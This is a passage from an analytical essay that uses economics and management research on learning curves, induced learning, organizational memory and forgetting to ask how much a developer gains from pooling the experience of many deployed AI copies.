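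An AI developer would have similar reasons to put its best engineers on its most popular products. If the model with the most users improves fastest, its engineers may deserve the credit. (How much of firms' improvement depends on such deliberate effort, which researchers call induced learning, is a question of its own.)

### What a clean test on AI would need

Between one AI release and the next, the developer usually trains a new model, gives it better tools and often allows it more computation per task, while the number of users also grows. A plot of the releases' performance against total use will therefore probably show a learning curve, even if use caused none of the improvement.

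According to What's New Under the Sun, the ideal experiment on learning curves would choose technologies at random, raise their production at different rates, later cut production of some of them to very little, and compare their costs with those of a control group. Nobody can run this experiment on whole industries, but an AI developer could run a better one, because it can restart from the same weights as often as it likes.

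The developer would start with one model and one set of tools and assign customers at random to groups, with a thousand tasks in the smallest group and a million in the largest. It would then train a separate copy of the model on each group's experience. Random assignment matters because customers who choose the strongest model may give it different work. A control model would get the same amount of additional training on data that did not come from customer use.

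If the model with a million tasks also gets a thousand times as much training computation, the extra computation is the equivalent of Calship's extra cranes. But if every model gets the same small amount, the largest group may not have enough to learn from all its experience. The developer should therefore vary experience and computation separately to see what each contributes. It should also fix the training method in advance. Otherwise its engineers would spend the most time on the largest group, as the chemical company did with its best sellers.

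All the updated models would then do the same new tasks, for customers outside the experiment, with equal computation per task. Testing them at the same time removes the effect of time. Price would be a poor measure of performance, because the cost of running a model can fall as more customers share the hardware. Speed alone would also be misleading, since a model might learn to finish sooner by skipping checks, much as the welders did. The developer would also have to count errors, including those discovered only months later.

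Plotting the error rates against the number of tasks would give a learning exponent for experience alone. If the model that learned from a million tasks did no better than the one that learned from a thousand, while the company's next release did much better than both, pooled experience did not drive the company's progress.

Outsiders can't run this experiment, but they could look for something like the wartime cutbacks, such as a court order or a dispute with a distributor that sharply reduces the use of one product for months, for reasons unrelated to its quality. If the product kept improving at the same rate while its developer's research continued, use was probably not the main cause of the improvement. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the developer might have moved its engineers to something else.

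## Automatic learning and deliberate engineering

The chemical company cut its costs mostly through research into its production processes. This is induced learning, which comes from deliberate effort such as experiments, engineering changes and training. Autonomous learning, at the other end of the range, comes from repeating the work without a special effort to improve it. A worker who gets faster at drilling the same holes is learning autonomously, while an engineer's redesign of the fixture that holds the part is induced learning. In *Inside the Learning Curve*, a review of research on organizational learning, Lapré (2011) credits the distinction to a 1965 paper by Levy.

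How much a million AI copies would gain from pooling their experience depends on whether automatic learning or deliberate engineering produced the learning curves that firms recorded.

Jovanovic (1995) suspects that a lot of apparent learning by doing results from costly investment. This investment has lasting effects, and companies concentrate it at the start of a new product or process, when they train the workforce, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running. But he still thinks the number of examples and experiments makes a strong case that learning by doing matters.

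### One slope from two sources

Suppose unit cost y depends on cumulative output Q and also on cumulative engineering effort E, meaning all the hours that engineers have spent improving the process:

log y = constant − b₁ log Q − b₂ log E

Here b₁ is the exponent for autonomous learning and b₂ the exponent for induced learning. If the company adds engineering hours in proportion to output, log E equals log Q plus a constant, and the equation becomes

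log y = new constant − (b₁ + b₂) log Q

A plot of cost against output shows only the combined effect of practice and engineering. A plant on an 80% curve has a learning exponent of 0.32, which could come entirely from practice, entirely from engineering or from any mixture of the two.

The split between b₁ and b₂ makes a large difference to a forecast. Suppose b₁ is 0.12 and b₂ is 0.20. If output and engineering both grow a thousandfold, cost falls to 11% of its starting level, as the 80% curve implies. If output grows a thousandfold and engineering stays constant, cost falls only to 44%. If b₁ is zero, growth in output alone does not reduce cost.

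To separate the two, researchers need records of the engineering itself, from a plant where it didn't simply rise in step with output.

### When the effort backfires

Adler and Clark (1991), in *Behind the Learning Curve*, used records of this kind from two manufacturing departments of an electronic equipment company to model productivity as a function of cumulative output, engineering changes and workforce training. Lapré reports that in one department engineering changes raised productivity and training lowered it, while in the other the effects were reversed.

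One explanation is that engineers make changes for different reasons. Changes that make a product easier to build should raise productivity, while changes that make it work better can disrupt the people building it. The company may still have been right to make the second kind, since customers presumably valued the improvement and productivity figures don't include that value. Two departments are too few to establish a rule, but they show that b₂ can be negative. Dutton and Thomas collected progress ratios ranging from 55% to 108%, so costs can even rise with experience overall.

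In a 2000 paper also called *Behind the Learning Curve*, Lapré, Mukherjee and Van Wassenhove studied a decade of quality improvement projects at a tire cord factory to see which kinds of effort help. In an earlier paper on 62 of the factory's projects, they had distinguished two things a project can produce. Know-why is a better understanding of cause and effect, which the factory got from science and statistical experiments. Know-how is confirmation that a particular action gives a particular result. For the 2000 paper, they counted how many projects of each type the factory had completed over time and estimated how each count affected the waste rate, the percentage of products scrapped.

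| Type of project | Know-why | Know-how | Effect on waste reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting | Low | Low | None detected |
| Artisan skills | Low | High | None detected |
| Nonvalidated theories | High | Low | Slowed it |
| Operationally validated theories | High | High | Sped it up |

Only a quarter of the projects fell into the last group. The rest had no measurable effect on waste or made it worse. The theories that slowed progress often came from experts in central research and development, whose insights were not developed enough for a full-scale factory.

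It is less obvious why a fix that works should do nothing if nobody can explain it. Lapré and colleagues suggest that knowledge gained in one part of a complex, changing factory is hard to spread to the rest, and that a tested fix spreads more easily with an explanation. That is plausible, but they call the research exploratory, and it concerns one factory. Their counts can also only go up over time, so they may partly reflect other changes during the same period.

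The firm found a way to get more of the useful projects. It set up a production line specifically to learn through scientific experiments, and the line had very large gains in productivity, as Lapré and Van Wassenhove describe in *Creating and Transferring Knowledge for Productivity Improvement in Factories*. According to Lapré, this line consistently produced projects with both an explanation and a working fix.

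Other studies in Lapré's review found more benefit from deliberate effort. Ittner and colleagues found that spending on quality engineering and preventive design work reduced defects. Arthur and Huntley found that costs at an auto-parts plant fell as managers implemented more employee suggestions. Training did harm in one of the departments Adler and Clark studied, but it helped in semiconductor plants when it taught workers to monitor the process statistically.

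### Inside the chip plants

Semiconductor manufacturing is probably the clearest case of induced learning. The usual measure of performance is yield, the share of chips that work. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, concluded that the learning curve there was the product of deliberate activity and not a byproduct of volume. But in Lapré's summary of their detailed results, this held only for new processes, where yields rose with cumulative engineering and not with cumulative volume, while both mattered for mature processes.

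Repetition alone achieves little in a chip plant because a machine with a wrong setting will repeat the same mistake indefinitely. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) describes a process with several hundred steps on highly automated machines, where about 1,000 settings interact to determine the yield. To correct a mistake, somebody has to notice it, work out which setting is responsible and change that setting without upsetting the others.

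To test a change, engineers usually split a batch of 25 or 50 silicon wafers just before the step it affects. Half go through that step the old way and half the new way, and then all of them go through the rest of the plant together. At the end, the engineers compare the average yields of the two groups. But yields vary a lot from wafer to wafer for other reasons, such as stray particles and machine wear, so engineers can miss a real improvement or see one where there is none.

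Bohn used detailed yield data from five plants to simulate the same experiment in each. In four of the five, the engineers would have had more than a 20% chance of overlooking a 3% improvement. Most improvements after a product's first year are no bigger than that, yet by Bohn's figures a single percentage point on one product could be worth $250,000 to $2.5 million a year. Two plants with equal output and equally good engineers could still learn at different speeds because one has noisier experiments.

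The engineers are also in short supply. Hatch and Mowery found that introducing a new process disrupted learning on the existing ones, because engineers left them to debug the new one. The existing lines kept accumulating production experience but improved more slowly.

### Sixteen hospitals

Surgery depends much more on people than chipmaking does, so it is a useful test of whether practice is enough. In *Organizational Differences in Rates of Learning*, Pisano, Bohmer and Edmondson (2001) used data on 660 patients to follow 16 hospitals as they adopted a new, less invasive heart operation. All the teams had excellent reputations and took the same three-day course. The operation gave the staff assisting the surgeon bigger roles, so each team had to learn to work together in a new way.

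Hospitals performed the operation faster with experience, but they improved at very different rates. INFORMS's *Teamwork Characterizes Surgical Teams That Are Faster Learners of New Procedures* (2001), a summary by the journal's publisher, reports that by the 40th operation, the fastest hospital took an estimated 143 minutes and the slowest 305, after the researchers adjusted the times to make the operations comparable.

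The fastest hospital hadn't started out fast. For its first seven cases, its predicted time was worse than average. By the 50th it was down to 132 minutes, against an average of 220. If these times follow the standard curve, they imply a progress ratio of about 78% for this hospital and roughly 94% for the average one. A thousandfold increase in experience would then be worth a factor of twelve on the first curve and less than two on the second. (No heart operation could actually get that short, so this only illustrates how different the slopes are.)

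At the fast hospital, the surgeon picked people who had worked well together before and kept the team unchanged for the first 15 cases. Departments began coordinating before the first operation. One of the worst performers, a famous academic center, chose its team mostly by availability and did not meet to discuss cases beforehand. A surgeon there said he tried something new every time.

These details come from comparing two hospitals, so they can't show which habits mattered or whether the surgeons simply differed in skill. The study also measured speed, not patient outcomes. Still, the variation in slopes is hard to reconcile with a fixed return to practice. Preparing a team and keeping it together are deliberate choices, but they worked here by making each repetition more instructive. In the equation above, b₁ therefore depends on how managers organize the work.

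### When practice is enough

Practice seems to help most where people do the work themselves and can see the results quickly. Lapré notes that members of a stable team learn who is best at which role and come to trust one another, without anyone having to engineer it. Deliberate effort matters more when a process is new, when machines do most of the work, or when a fault appears far from its cause.

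People may meet a problem repeatedly and learn nothing from it. Lapré describes a study in which Tucker and colleagues watched hospital nurses deal with 120 problems. A tally of experience would count all 120, but in 92% of them the nurses patched the problem and ignored possible root causes. They did so because they were busy, because it felt good to cope independently, and because looking for the cause might have meant interrupting a doctor.

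Some kinds of experience are also more useful than others. One study in Lapré's review found that a plant's cumulative number of defective units predicted its improvement better than its cumulative number of good ones. Only two studies, Mishina's work on the B-17 and the study of the tire-cord factory, compared cumulative output, elapsed time and the highest output yet achieved, and both found that the highest output yet achieved was the best predictor. Raising output to a new level confronts a plant with new problems, which making more units at the usual rate may not do.

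### What a million sessions are worth

An AI model with frozen weights is more like a chip plant's machine than like a surgical team. It will make the same mistake in its millionth session as in its first unless something outside the session changes it. People do some autonomous learning just by working, but someone has to build a way for a deployed model to learn from its sessions.

Developers can build automatic learning where the work produces quick, clear feedback. Cursor Tab, for example, learns from which suggested edits programmers accept. Engineers had to design that system, but nobody has to investigate each rejected suggestion, so the model in effect learns by doing.

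Most jobs don't supply such a clean signal. Suppose a client ignores a report that an AI consultant wrote. The analysis may have been wrong, or the report too long, or the client may have run out of money. To get a lesson out of the session log, someone has to find the cause, devise a change, test it and make sure it doesn't damage something else.

Testing alone uses a lot of experience. Suppose a model completes 70% of tasks and a change would raise that to 71%. To detect the gain, the developer needs about 26,000 tasks with each version, assuming a 20% chance of missing a real improvement and a 5% chance of accepting a useless change. A million tasks would allow only 19 such tests, or about 180 if the developer were looking for gains of three points.

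This is a reason to expect engineering to limit the speed of pooled learning. With a thousand times as many sessions, the developer would have more problems to choose from, but the same engineers would investigate and fix about as many as before. If they were also working on the next model, the current one might hardly improve, as happened on the existing lines in the chip plants.

### Whether AI can do its own engineering

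The opposing view is that AI systems could do the engineering themselves. They can already write code and run experiments. Copies of a model could read a million logs, which no team of people could do, and sort the failures by likely cause. The developer could assign these copies only to this work, so they wouldn't be too busy for it, as the nurses were. They could also test a change by running the old and new versions on exactly the same tasks. That is a better experiment than Bohn's split batch, since no two wafers are identical, and it should need far fewer tasks than calculated above.

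Reruns work best for tasks that happen entirely on a computer and have a checkable result, such as fixing a bug. Nobody can rerun a negotiation with the same client. A change in how an AI advises companies on hiring may take a year to evaluate, no matter how many copies analyze it.

AI engineers could also make the problem of bad lessons worse. Suppose copies propose 1,000 changes, of which 100 are useful, and the tests have the error rates given above. About 80 useful changes pass, along with 45 useless or harmful ones. If the copies instead propose 10,000 changes, of which still only 100 are useful, the same 80 pass, along with 495 bad ones. The tire-cord factory had trouble with plausible theories that had not been tested in production, and a language model can generate those very easily. So testing would have to improve as the number of ideas grew. If copies of one model both propose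 the changes and judge the results, the judges may miss the same flaws as the proposers.

The gain also depends on how much human work remains. If AI does 90% of the work on each improvement project in almost no time and people still have to do the other 10%, the same people can complete ten times as many projects. That is a big increase, but far less than a thousandfold. In the earlier example, with exponents of 0.12 and 0.20, a thousand times the experience and ten times the engineering would reduce cost to 28% of its starting level, compared with 44% with no additional engineering and 11% with a thousand times as much.

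A developer's announcement that AI does most of its research would therefore be weak evidence of how fast learning is going, because the work still done by people may limit the speed. Better evidence would be how many projects the developer completes per month, how often people have to step in, and how many of the accepted changes still help when retested on new work.

If AI does take over the whole job, improvement could become very fast. The amount of engineering would then depend mostly on how much computation the developer devotes to it, which a lab with few customers could also buy. Customer sessions would still reveal problems that no one thought to test for, but otherwise the speedup would come more from automated research than from pooling what the copies learned at work.

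## Where an organization's knowledge is kept

A firm gets lasting value from a lesson, whether it comes from practice or from engineering, only if the lesson is kept where later workers can use it. Patel argued that human firms cannot spread knowledge the way AI copies could, because nobody can copy a person. That would be less of a handicap if most of a firm's knowledge were in things it can copy rather than in people's heads.

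### People, tools and routines

An organization keeps its knowledge in what researchers call repositories. The three main ones are people, tools and routines. A routine is a pattern of work that a group repeats, such as the order in which a team assembles a car door.

The same lesson can often be kept in any of the three. Suppose workers at a car plant keep scratching a trim panel as they fit it. An experienced worker may remember to tilt the panel, the plant may add the tilt to the sequence everybody follows, or an engineer may build a fixture that holds the panel at the right angle. When the experienced worker is absent, her memory prevents no scratches, but the fixture still works, even for someone who doesn't know why the panel is tilted.

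This list is a simplification. In 1991 Walsh and Ungson proposed a framework that *Understanding Organizational Memory* describes as the first to bring the subject together. They placed an organization's memory in its individuals, its culture, its ways of turning inputs into outputs, its structure and its physical workplace. *Knowledge transfer* (Argote and Ingram, 2000) places knowledge in people, tools and tasks, and in the networks that connect them. Tasks correspond roughly to routines in the list used here. Culture has no obvious place in that list because it is partly what people believe and partly how they habitually work.

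A plant can improve a lot without new tools. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes the Horndal steelworks in Sweden. For 15 years from the mid-1930s, its owners paid only for minor repairs and replacements for broken equipment, yet output per worker rose by about 2% a year, or roughly 35% in total. The gains must have been mostly in people, routines or small adjustments to the old machines, but nobody can tell which from the output figures.

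### Knowing who knows what

People in an organization also share knowledge of who knows what, which researchers call transactive memory. Argote and Ren (2012) describe it in *Transactive Memory Systems*. It gives each member access to more than she knows herself. Colleagues also pass new information to whoever specializes in the subject, which makes that person more specialized still. People seem to rely heavily on these contacts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough*, someone with a question is roughly five times as likely to ask a friend or colleague as to look it up elsewhere.

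Argote and Ren give the example of a market research team. One member handles sampling and data analysis, another writes the questions, and a third runs the survey and deals with the client. If the question writer joins a different team, her new colleagues may expect her to do the sampling as well. She would then be less useful than she was on her old team, even though she has forgotten nothing.

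A network is also easier to damage than a collection of individuals. A group of ten people contains 45 pairs who may have learned how to work together. If three people leave, 70% of the people remain but only 47% of the pairs. If five leave, 50% of the people remain but only 22% of the pairs. This measure is crude because some pairs matter far more than others. Replacements can't quickly restore the lost knowledge, since people learn each other's strengths mostly by working and training together.

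Networks also include tools and tasks. A crew may know that one machine needs a slower setting for parts from a certain supplier. If the company moves the machine to a plant with another supplier, the setting may be wrong, and if it moves the crew, their knowledge may be useless. Argote and Ingram argue that such interactions among people, tools and tasks are the hardest knowledge to transfer because they are the least likely to fit a new context. They expect interactions involving people to transfer more easily within a firm than between firms, because people in the same firm are more alike. Both claims are theoretical, and only measurements of transfer between sites can show how large these differences are.

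Routines depend less on particular people. The steps for assembling a product are the same whoever performs them, so Argote and Ren expect an organization that relies on routines to suffer less when staff leave.

### Written and unwritten knowledge

Some knowledge, such as how tight a bolt should be, is easy to write down in a manual, but tacit knowledge is hard to write down. A machinist, for example, may hear that a drill is about to break without being able to describe the sound.

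Workers could explain a lot of unwritten knowledge, but nobody has asked them, or it changes too often to be worth recording. A company can collect this knowledge by interviewing people before they leave. Interviews won't capture the sound of the drill, which a newcomer probably has to learn by standing next to the machinist.

Unwritten knowledge can be kept outside people's heads. The tilted fixture preserves a lesson without words, and a team may follow a routine that nobody wrote down. A firm can also keep the benefit of tacit knowledge after losing the knowledge itself. For example, if one worker has a knack for forcing a badly shaped part into place, an engineer can change the part so that nobody needs the knack.

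Written knowledge may be useless without people who can apply it. For example, an instruction to replace any worn seal helps only someone who can recognize a worn seal.

### A year at a car plant

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the car plant where workers and auditors traced a bad fit to the chemistry of a molded part. In *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, Levitt, List and Syverson (2012) tracked nearly 200,000 cars built there over one production year. For each car, the plant's software recorded any defects and several hundred operations, in some cases down to the force a wrench applied to a bolt.

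The plant was in many ways starting over, with a redesigned car, a new layout, and workers who had just switched from individual tasks to teams.

In mid-August, the average car had about 70 defects. Eight weeks later it had about 20, and by the end of the year about 10. The learning exponent was about 0.3, which is a progress ratio of 81%.

Levitt and colleagues give two figures for the drop in defects over the first eight weeks. In the introduction to their working paper they put it at more than 80%, and Syverson (2012) repeats that figure in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*. In their results they put it at 70%, which matches a fall from 70 defects to 20. The lower figure is probably closer, because cumulative output grew a hundredfold in those eight weeks, which with an exponent of 0.3 implies a fall of about 75%. Scores from the company's audits of finished cars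 also fell by about 70% in the first eight to ten weeks, so workers hadn't simply stopped reporting problems. The abstract of the journal version, by Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), gives no figure.

The plant had a system for turning workers' observations into changes on the line. Each team looked after five consecutive operations and wrote its problems on a whiteboard. According to Chicago Booth, managers came by about every two weeks and worked out with the team what to fix and how, for example by rearranging tools or regrouping steps. A worker could therefore contribute a lesson by noticing a recurring problem, without having to explain her own skill.

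Seven weeks after the first shift started, the plant added a second shift of new workers. They were probably less experienced on average, Syverson told Chicago Booth, because assignments depend largely on seniority and most experienced workers choose the first shift. They prepared by watching the first shift at their stations for a week. They started with slightly fewer defects than the first shift had at the time, and they averaged 5–10% fewer over the year. If the plant's knowledge had been mainly in the first shift's heads, the new workers should have made far more mistakes.

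Introducing new versions of the car had the opposite effect:

| What changed | What stayed the same | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| A second shift started | The car, equipment and procedures | Slightly fewer than on the first shift |
| Model 2 arrived, 17 weeks into the year | Workforce and most equipment | Much higher than on Model 1, then level with it after four weeks |
| Model 3 arrived, 13 weeks after Model 2 | Workforce and most equipment | Still about 16 per car in the last 12 weeks, against about 8 on each of the others |

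Defects on Model 1, the original model, also rose by almost 10% while the plant was starting up Model 2, and by almost 30% while it was starting up Model 3. Model 3 was a specialized version of Model 1, and Levitt and colleagues suggest that solving Model 3's problems drew resources away from Model 1, the model most similar to it.

So new workers did well on a car the plant was used to building, but even experienced workers did badly when the model was new. Much of what the plant had learned was apparently specific to one car, such as where the tools should be and which step should come first. Some of it was more general, since Model 2 started with fewer defects than Model 1 had.

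### How much the workers still mattered

In the abstract of the 2013 version, Levitt and colleagues conclude that the workers did not retain most of the knowledge, though they played an important part in passing it on. Evidence from the second shift strongly supports this conclusion, but some of the other evidence is weaker.

Absences had little effect on defects. When a department had 10% more absences than usual, its defects were about 1.5% higher. Levitt and colleagues estimate that holding absences to the level of the plant's better weeks would have lowered average defects by only about 1%. But team members rotated through each other's tasks and helped out when needed, so they could cover for a missing colleague. A plant could therefore depend heavily on what its workers know collectively and still lose little when a few of them are absent.

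The same stations tended to have problems on both shifts. About 64% of the stations in the worst fifth on the first shift in a given week were also in the worst fifth on the second, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Levitt and colleagues take this as another sign that knowledge belongs to the station as well as to the people working there. They acknowledge that both shifts may have received the same bad parts. A difficult operation would also be difficult for any crew, so a station could have problems on both shifts even if the knowledge was kept elsewhere.

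Mistakes kept spreading from car to car at about the same rate all year. A defect on one car led, on average, to about a tenth of a defect on the next car in line, perhaps because the worker fell behind while fixing it. This effect should have shrunk if workers had been getting much better at recovering from mistakes, so its persistence fits the view that the plant improved by removing the causes of defects.

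The second shift's advantage is harder to explain. Levitt and colleagues point out that even perfect teaching during the week of observation would only have brought the newcomers level with the first shift. Shared tools would also only have brought them level, since both shifts used them, so something else must have put the second shift ahead. First-shift defects were about 15% above trend while the second shift was starting up, possibly because managers were busy with the newcomers. That could explain the early gap, but not one that lasted, on average, all year.

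### Two earlier studies of shifts

Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991), in *Organizational Learning Curves*, had already used the start of a second shift as a test, at a plant that added one several months into production. They reasoned that if all the plant's knowledge were in its technology, the second shift should get the full benefit of it, because both shifts use the same machines. A substantial part of the knowledge carried over when the second shift started, but not all of it. Once both shifts were running, each benefited only partly from what the other learned. Some knowledge therefore seems to have stayed with the people on a shift, or with their own ways of working.

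Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996) repeated this kind of analysis in *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer* and also examined whether the two shifts learned at different rates. According to Levitt and colleagues, Epple's team too found that learning carried over from one shift to the other, and took this as a sign that the gains belonged more to the organization than to its line workers.

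"Substantial" transfer can still leave out a lot of experience, because learning curves flatten. With an exponent of 0.3, a shift that starts with half of the first shift's experience has only 23% more defects, and one that starts with a tenth of it has twice as many. A manager who sees the new shift come within 25% of the first shift's defect rate may therefore not realize that about half of the experience did not carry over.

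Even complete transfer to a new shift would not show whether the knowledge was in tools or routines, because a new shift usually takes over both. The comparison also can't show why the car plant did better than the plant in the 1991 study. The whiteboards may be the reason. If so, managers can partly choose how much knowledge stays with workers.

### If everyone left overnight

Suppose every employee of the car plant, including the managers and engineers, left one night, and an equally able but entirely new workforce arrived in the morning. The machines, manuals and software would all still be there.

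The second shift's good start suggests that an entirely new workforce could build a familiar car better than one might expect. The tools would be where the old teams had put them, and the software would still prompt workers to check particular operations. But the second shift had spent a week watching experienced people, and managers who knew the plant were still there to help. The new workforce would have neither advantage, so it would probably do worse than the second shift, perhaps much worse.

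The plant would lose its tacit skills and its network of who knows what. When the paint line stopped, nobody would know who had fixed it last time. The plant would also lose the reasons behind many of its arrangements, unless someone had recorded them. A new engineer might see no purpose in the tilted fixture and straighten it, and the scratches would come back. The whiteboards would still list the old teams' complaints, but no one would remember which fixes those teams had tried.

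Much of this might not show up in the defect counts while the plant kept making the same car from the same parts. The harm would appear with the next model, because the plant started poorly on each new one even with its experienced people. Argote and Ren cite a simulation in which knowing who knows what was more valuable when problems changed and old knowledge became obsolete than when problems stayed the same.

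Real cases of mass departure are harder to interpret. Levitt and colleagues mention research by Krueger and Mas on the tire maker Bridgestone/Firestone, where labor unrest led to high rates of defective tires. But workers in a bitter dispute may also be angry or careless, so we can't tell from the defects how much knowledge was missing.

A consulting firm would probably lose far more knowledge than a car plant if its staff were replaced. Its tools are mostly documents and ordinary office software, and much of its value lies in what its staff understand about particular clients. The new staff could learn from the files what the firm had recommended to each client, but often not what it had considered and rejected.

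## How fast organizational knowledge is lost

Most companies lose some knowledge all the time, as people retire, skills fade and files disappear. The standard learning curve leaves this out because it measures experience by cumulative output, which can only grow. An airplane that a company built ten years ago counts for as much as one it built last week. The argument for a capability jump also depends on learners keeping what they learn, which is its third premise. That premise is false for organizations if they forget quickly.

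### A stock that shrinks

To allow for forgetting, researchers replace cumulative output with a knowledge stock, which is accumulated experience minus whatever the organization has lost. The usual model is

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t)

where K(t) is the knowledge stock in month t and q(t) is that month's output. The retention rate λ is the share of the stock that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the organization forgets nothing and K is simply cumulative output. Unit cost then depends on K as it used to depend on Q, so y = aK^(-b).

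If output stays at q every month, the stock stops growing once each month's loss equals each month's gain. At that point K = λK + q, which gives

K = q/(1 − λ)

With λ at 0.75, the stock of knowledge settles at four months of output. A shipyard that launches ten ships a month ends up with a stock worth 40 ships, because each month it loses a quarter of the 40 and adds ten. If the yard then closes, its stock falls to 30 ships after a month and to about one after a year.

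A firm that forgets therefore stops improving if its output stays constant. At λ = 0.75, it comes within about 3% of its maximum stock of knowledge in a year. A pool of AI copies that lost knowledge at that rate would level off just as quickly unless the developer kept adding copies, and if the developer halved the fleet, the pool would eventually lose half its stock. A thousand copies would still have a thousand times the stock of one, so forgetting wouldn't reduce the advantage of pooling.

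Performance falls proportionally less than the stock of knowledge. On an 80% learning curve, losing a quarter of the stock raises unit cost by about 10%, and losing 97% of it triples unit cost.

### The shipyards again

*The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* (Argote, Beckman and Epple, 1990) estimated λ, the share of knowledge retained from one month to the next, from the records of 13 yards that built Liberty ships. The estimate was 0.75, with an interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.85. At 0.75, about 3% of a yard's knowledge would remain after a year without production, with a range of 0.6% to 14% across the interval.

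Labor turnover, an obvious possible cause, did not explain the loss, which makes the estimate puzzling. The yards were building a standard design repeatedly, so their knowledge should not have gone out of date within months, and a welder who welds every day has little opportunity to forget how.

Thompson had already found that better records of investment changed the estimates of how much these yards learned. In a second paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), he used archival records to re-estimate how much the yards forgot. His estimates were much lower than the earlier ones, and he concluded that the true rate of forgetting may well be zero. The records let him control for changes in the mix of ships, which matters because a yard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more labor per ship even if nobody has forgotten anything.

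Missing data on equipment could also make a yard appear to be losing knowledge. Suppose a yard's productivity rises while it installs cranes and levels off once it has enough of them. Someone who doesn't know about the cranes might conclude that the yard's knowledge had reached its ceiling of four months' output.

Other wartime factories give mixed evidence. If λ were 0.75, a sharp drop in output should soon raise labor hours per unit, because the stock of knowledge would shrink. Ford's hours per armored car kept falling instead. The stall at Boeing's B-17 plant when production slowed fits a stock at its ceiling, but it also fits Mishina's finding that peak output predicted productivity best.

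### Lockheed's rising hours

Forgetting is easier to see when a company's costs rise even as it gains experience. This happened at Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard analyzed the labor hours for nearly every plane. The 112th took 226,000 hours of direct labor, about a sixth as many as the first. Later planes took more, and hours peaked again with the 181st, which Lockheed finished in March 1980. Output had meanwhile varied between 4 and 42 planes a year.

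A standard learning curve with a progress ratio of about 70% fits the first 112 planes well, but no single curve of that kind fits the whole series. Benkard accounted for most of the discrepancy by adding one parameter, a monthly retention rate of 0.952.

Some of this apparent forgetting came from a change of product. In 1978 Lockheed began building a version with a shorter fuselage, the L-1011-500, and experience with the older versions was only partly useful for it. Benkard estimated that the first one needed about 25% more labor than another plane of the old type would have. When he allowed for this, the estimated retention rate rose to 0.960. That leaves 61% of the stock after a year, compared with 55% at the lower rate.

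Benkard also tried a model without forgetting, in which every plane took more labor once Lockheed was making two versions at once. It fitted almost as well overall, but he rejected it because labor hours per plane had started to rise before the new version arrived. The new version also took more and more labor to build for about two years, even though Lockheed was building faster and had added no further versions. Those two years are good evidence against the simpler model, but they are only one episode in the production of one airplane.

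Layoffs are a plausible cause of the knowledge loss at Lockheed. The company laid off workers when it cut production and often could not rehire them when orders recovered. Its union contract also let senior workers claim better jobs as they opened up and displace junior workers during layoffs. A single opening could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Benkard had no data on individual workers, so he could not tell how much of the loss came from turnover and how much from forgetting.

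If Benkard is right about forgetting, a company can save labor by building the same number of planes in less time. His estimates imply that Lockheed would have used 13% less labor per plane if it had built a single model at 40 a year instead of 20, since it would have had less time to forget between planes.

Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that researchers have overstated forgetting and that simpler explanations work at least as well. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, where they analyzed the costs of its MD-80 airliner. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they and Kleiner built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft. An airline with a grounded plane may demand that the manufacturer take a replacement part from an unfinished one.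 The model closely tracked the MD-80's costs, including a rise when output increased. For Lockheed's L-1011, they had to use a substitute measure of parts shortages, and they again found a much smaller role for forgetting.

Kleiner and colleagues also looked at costs around strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike and soon returned to normal, which they take as a sign that the organizations had forgotten nothing. But this is weak evidence against forgetting, because with Benkard's figures, a three-month interruption would leave 88% of the stock and raise labor hours by only about 8%. Strikers also usually return to their old jobs, while Lockheed often had to replace the people it laid off.

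Parts shortages are a more serious objection. They can worsen when a manufacturer speeds up production, which is also when it has to train new workers, so either could explain why hours rose with output. Without Lockheed's own records of shortages, it's hard to say how much of the rise was due to each.

### Following individual paramedics

Ambulance services make it easier to find out why knowledge disappears, because researchers can see who did each job. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance calls to accidents, assaults and other injuries in Mississippi from 2001 to 2005. They measured the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. They calculated each paramedic's experience from records going back to 1991. Dispatchers send the closest available crew, so experienced paramedics shouldn't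 get systematically easier or harder patients.

The ambulance companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, and therefore about 25% after a year. David and Brachet separated the experience of paramedics who were still at a company from that of paramedics who had left. The experience of those who stayed kept 77% of its value each quarter, or about 35% after a year. The experience of those who left kept only 37% each quarter, or about 2% after a year. David and Brachet attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover and 38% to the declining value of experience among people who stayed.

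David and Brachet also checked whether they could have detected the effect of turnover without tracking individuals. Earlier researchers had usually just added a firm's hiring and separation rates to their estimates. In the Mississippi data, those rates made no significant difference after controls for fixed differences between areas, even though turnover was the main cause of forgetting. The separation rate is the same whether a company loses its best veteran or a beginner.

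The shipyards may have lost knowledge through departures that their turnover figures did not capture, so the failure to find a link between turnover and forgetting is weaker evidence against one than it first appears.

Rapid forgetting did little harm here because experience had only a small effect. Each doubling of a paramedic's experience shortened the trip by about 2.5%, or just under a minute. A paramedic with a quarter as much effective experience as a colleague would take about two minutes longer. That could matter to a badly injured patient, but the effect is much smaller than the tripling of cost that a similar calculation gives for a closed shipyard on an 80% curve.

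### Why the estimates differ

Converted to the same units, the estimates range from almost total loss within a year to none:

| Setting | Study | Kept after a month | Kept after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty shipyards | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 75% | 3% |
| Liberty shipyards, archival records | Thompson | Much more, perhaps all | Much more, perhaps all |
| Ambulance companies | David and Brachet | 89% | 24% |
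| Lockheed L-1011 | Benkard | 96% | 61% |
| Hardware factory | Egelman and colleagues | No loss detected | No loss detected |

The last row comes from ten years of weekly data on the factory that made thousands of variations for individual buyers. Egelman and colleagues looked for depreciation of knowledge there and found no evidence of it, although the factory went through several generations of its main product. They warn that a change of product can look like forgetting. Workers may apply habits from the old product that cause mistakes on the new one, so their productivity falls even though they still remember the old product.

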